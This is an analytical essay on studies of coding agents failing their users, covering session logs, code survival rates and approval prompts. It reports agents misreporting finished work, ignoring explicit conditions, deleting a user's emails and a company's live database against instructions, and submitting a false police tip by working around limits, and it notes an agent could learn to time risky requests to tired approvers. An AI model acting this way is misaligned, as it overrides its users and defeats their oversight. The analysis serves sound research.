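*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 projects. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had published themselves. The other 5,785 came from the first release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In some sessions the agent worked inside the developer's code editor, while in others the developer instructed it from a command line and typically left it to do more on its own.

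The study counts a misalignment only if the developer visibly objects. Suppose the developer of the online shop tells an agent to fix the double discount without touching the tests, and it edits one anyway. The study counts this as an episode if she writes "I said leave the tests alone", but not if she restores the test herself without comment.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It supported each episode with quotations. In a second pass, the same model rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes it had found. About 42% of the rejected episodes were based on the model's own expectations of how an agent should behave. For example, it had criticised an agent for not asking first when the developer had never complained about it. Most of the others depended on something the log didn't show. Two experts checked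 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven symptoms. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a condition the developer had set | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
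| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed on a missing database column |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the format of a presentation when asked why one slide was landscape |
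| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's system did not accept |

They also identified seven causes, one of which is that the log does not reveal the cause.

| Apparent cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
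| The agent acted before examining enough of the project | 11.1% |
| The agent widened the task | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation | 4.3% |
| The agent's usual practice overrode an explicit wish | 2.4% |

The causes are less certain than the symptoms. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes chose exactly the same causes in only 65% of them. The most common cause, that the agent did not follow an instruction, also explains little. Nearly three-quarters of the broken conditions have this cause, but not following an instruction is almost the same thing as breaking a condition.

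The misread requests are closer to the problem Leike and colleagues posed in 2018. In 44% of them, the developer left out something important and the agent filled the gap with something plausible but wrong. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent added a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The agent called this pagination, which is defensible, but the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

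### The cost and the change over time

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the agent damaged nothing. In 8.4%, it caused damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, for example when an agent deleted work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because developers were watching and stepped in. When agents caused damage, it affected systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases in command-line sessions and 1.6% in editors.

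Developers usually had to ask for a repair. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after a complaint in 91.5% and without one in 3.0%. These figures partly reflect the method, since an episode is recorded only if the developer objects, so the data omit mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired first. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, probably because people report failures more often than they confirm that a repair worked.

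Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 1,000 user messages fell by about eight each month, based on a straight line fitted to the data. Broken conditions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes over the same period, but they did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate was falling. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of broken conditions rose from 30% to 45%, broken conditions would still fall from 3 to 2.7 per 100 messages.

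Both trends may come partly from command-line sessions becoming more common during the study. These sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions, and a larger share of inaccurate self-reports. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share of broken conditions still rose clearly in both. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

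The researchers suggest that training rewards favour working code and finished tasks, while it is harder to measure whether agents follow developers' conditions and report honestly. That would fit the experiments in which agents learned shortcuts from tests. The logs can't confirm it because they don't show how the agents were trained.

### What developers kept

The current version of SWE-chat, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects, with more than 229,000 user prompts and two million agent tool calls. The developers had all installed Entire.io, a program that logs their sessions and links each one to the code they later *committed*, or saved to the project's history. This lets Baumann and colleagues compare what users said about the work with what they did with it.

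Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Users deleted about 30%, the largest loss. The rest of the loss includes lines that the agent itself rewrote, often after a complaint. To check whether users had deleted lines but put the same idea elsewhere, the researchers examined 100 deletions by hand. In 92 of them, the code did not come back in any form.

In the April release the survival rate was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the data also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. A fair comparison would follow the same developers on similar work.

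The survival of an agent's code is also weaker evidence of user satisfaction than it seems. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the user and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may mean either better code or less checking. But a security scanner found about three times as many new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the first group (0.47, compared with 0.15). Almost all users want secure code, but they rarely remember to ask for it.

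### Three kinds of pushback

SWE-chat sorts users' objections into three kinds. In a *correction*, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked ("the discount doesn't apply to gift cards"). In a *rejection*, she refuses the work without saying what she wants instead ("undo that"). In a *failure report*, she says the result doesn't work ("it still charges £48.60").

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns. The figure rises to 50.2% when it includes interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

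These figures include more than the agents' mistakes, because the definition of a correction also covers changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, so most of the work seems to have got done, with corrections along the way. The small model that labelled the pushback agreed with human experts 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

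How much friction researchers find depends heavily on what they count. Tang and colleagues found about one episode per 20 messages in command-line sessions, some of which are also in SWE-chat, while the Qwen team labelled 20% of rounds in its own company's data negative. Because Tang and colleagues group related complaints into one episode and keep only those with good evidence, their figure is closer to a count of distinct misunderstandings, while Baumann and colleagues' is closer to a count of how often a user has to steer the agent.

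Users pushed back most, at 74%, in two groups of prompts, one of them about the visible parts of websites and apps. Agents may be worse at this work, or users may notice its faults more easily.

### What first requests leave out

Liu and colleagues, who built the TiGanEval benchmark, had people read 100 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in those sessions, the readers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% before the user mentioned them.

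The evidence for such an inference could come from the project or from errors and results that had appeared during the session. The agent could have worked out some of the 52% only after its first attempt had failed, so the share of missing requirements it could have known at the start is smaller. The readers also knew what the user would ask for next, which makes a requirement look more obvious than it was. Even with this hindsight, they did not think the agent could have worked out the other 48% without the user.

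Tang and colleagues blame unclear or incomplete instructions for only 15% of episodes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the figures above, because an incomplete instruction does no harm if the agent guesses correctly or the user fills the gap in time. Many users probably expect to add details as they go.

### An inbox that the agent was told not to touch

In the best-known case involving email, the agent acted against an explicit instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. She was using OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on the user's own computer and can give it access to the user's accounts. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue saw this happening and told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran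 to the computer and stopped it there.

Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked well. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. When a long task fills the context, the software around the model replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost in this step.

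Suppose the context holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the context throughout. In an inbox of several thousand, the agent reaches the limit after about 400 emails. Yue could not have found the problem by repeating the small test.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Her question had just reminded it of the instruction, so its answer is poor evidence against her explanation, which depends on what was in its context when it deleted the emails.

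### Inferring a wish and keeping to one

Yue had told her agent what she wanted, so it did not have to infer it. A better model of her preferences would not have restored the condition that was lost when the software summarised the conversation. The software could have kept that condition outside the part of the conversation it summarises, or prevented the agent from deleting anything until she pressed a button.

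Good inference about what the user wanted could still have limited the damage. Even if the agent remembered only that it was tidying somebody's inbox, it could have archived the emails or asked first, as in the calculation about Nora's newsletters.

Ji and colleagues cite another case from 2026 in which the agent seems to have failed to infer an unstated limit. It was reportedly working for a company called PocketOS on a task in a *staging environment*, a copy of a system for trying out changes. The instruction did not restrict it to the copy. It deleted the company's live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

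Inferring a condition and keeping to it can be hard to separate in practice. Tang and colleagues illustrate broken conditions with an agent that changed a login system in a way that destroyed users' data. After the developer complained, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the data again. Only the first failure was a problem of inference, because the complaint had made it plain that the data should be kept.

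Across the whole dataset, broken conditions are more common than misread requests, at 38% versus 27%. The real difference may be smaller, because developers are likely to complain when an agent ignores an explicit order but may let it pass when a page looks slightly different from what they imagined. Still, thousands of these complaints concern something the developer had already said, so getting better at guessing unstated wishes would not resolve them.

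Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 describes both kinds of failure. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), this happened during tests. In one case, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

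The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. It is debatable whether a false tip counts as destructive, but it is obvious even without a written rule that the person who set the task would not want one. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September. No user was there to object, so a study that relied on users' complaints would have missed the case.

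### What approval says about intention

Yue required the agent to wait for her approval. Coding agents often do this by default, asking before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people approve without thinking, because careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

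These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an agent can learn from an approval. Suppose that one command in 100 is something the user would refuse if she read it properly, and that she catches such commands as often as the testers did. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are unwanted, and she refuses 14 of those and approves 86. If she approves 9,700 commands altogether, 0.9% of them are unwanted, compared with 1% of all 10,000, so the agent learns almost nothing from her approval. It learns more from a refusal, since 14 of the 300 refused commands, or nearly 5%, are unwanted.

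Approvals would also make a weak reward. In this example, she approves 86% of unwanted commands and refuses about 3% of wanted ones, so the average reward for a wanted command is only 0.11 higher than for an unwanted one, when the gap could be as large as 1. She also catches fewer unwanted commands as the session goes on, so an agent trained on her approvals could learn to save its riskiest requests for late in the session.

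The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users, who have something to lose, may be more careful. Anthropic also published the experiment to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. But its records of real use are consistent with the experiment's results. Of the sessions with manual approval that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for.

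Many users also give their approval in advance. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users write such rules because they trust the agent or are tired of being asked, so a rule isn't evidence that the user wants the next command.

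People seem to judge plans much more actively than single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the step in which the agent finishes its plan and asks to begin makes up only 0.1% of tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, so the user can compare it with what she wants. To judge a single command, she has to work out what it does and why the agent needs it.

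A user's approval of a plan shows what they want only if the plan mentions the consequence they would object to. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it set out to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the agent had first presented a plan to "remove old branches", the user could have approved it without wanting the shared branches deleted.

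### What the logs miss

A log of complaints contains only the faults that someone noticed and reported. SWE-chat also misses many failed sessions, because a user who abandons the agent's work usually doesn't commit the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

The developers in both datasets chose to publish their sessions, and many are early adopters. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The datasets leave out private company code and most users who can't program and rely on an agent to do it for them. These users would probably notice fewer faults, so their logs might show less friction even if the agent's work were worse.

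No set of records this large exists for email. Programmers already share their work in public, but inboxes contain other people's private information, and we know about Yue's inbox only because she chose to describe it. The coding results may also be a poor guide to the damage an email agent can do. Only 11 of 16,118 coding episodes did damage that was hard to undo, partly because developers keep old versions of their code, but nobody can unsend a letter to a client. The log may not even include the user's complaint. If Nora's agent misses the form that her solicitor needs by five o'clock, she may first hear of it when the solicitor rings, and she will then work out what went wrong by talking to the solicitor rather than the agent.
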